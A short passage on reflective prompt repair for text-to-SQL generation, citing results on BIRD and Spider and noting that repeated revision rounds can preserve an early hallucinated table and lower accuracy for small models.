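There is evidence that aiming a repair at one stage helps. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model assigns each error to a stage and revises only that stage's prompt. The system got 65.2% of BIRD questions right when it received specific feedback on the error, and 61.0% when the feedback was general.

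Mohr and colleagues' results are also a reason to re-test after every repair. Accuracy on Spider rose for about three rounds of revision and then levelled off, but with the two smallest models it fell by 5 to 8 points between the third and sixth rounds. They found cases in which an early round added a nonexistent table to the query, and later rounds refined the rest of the query without removing it.
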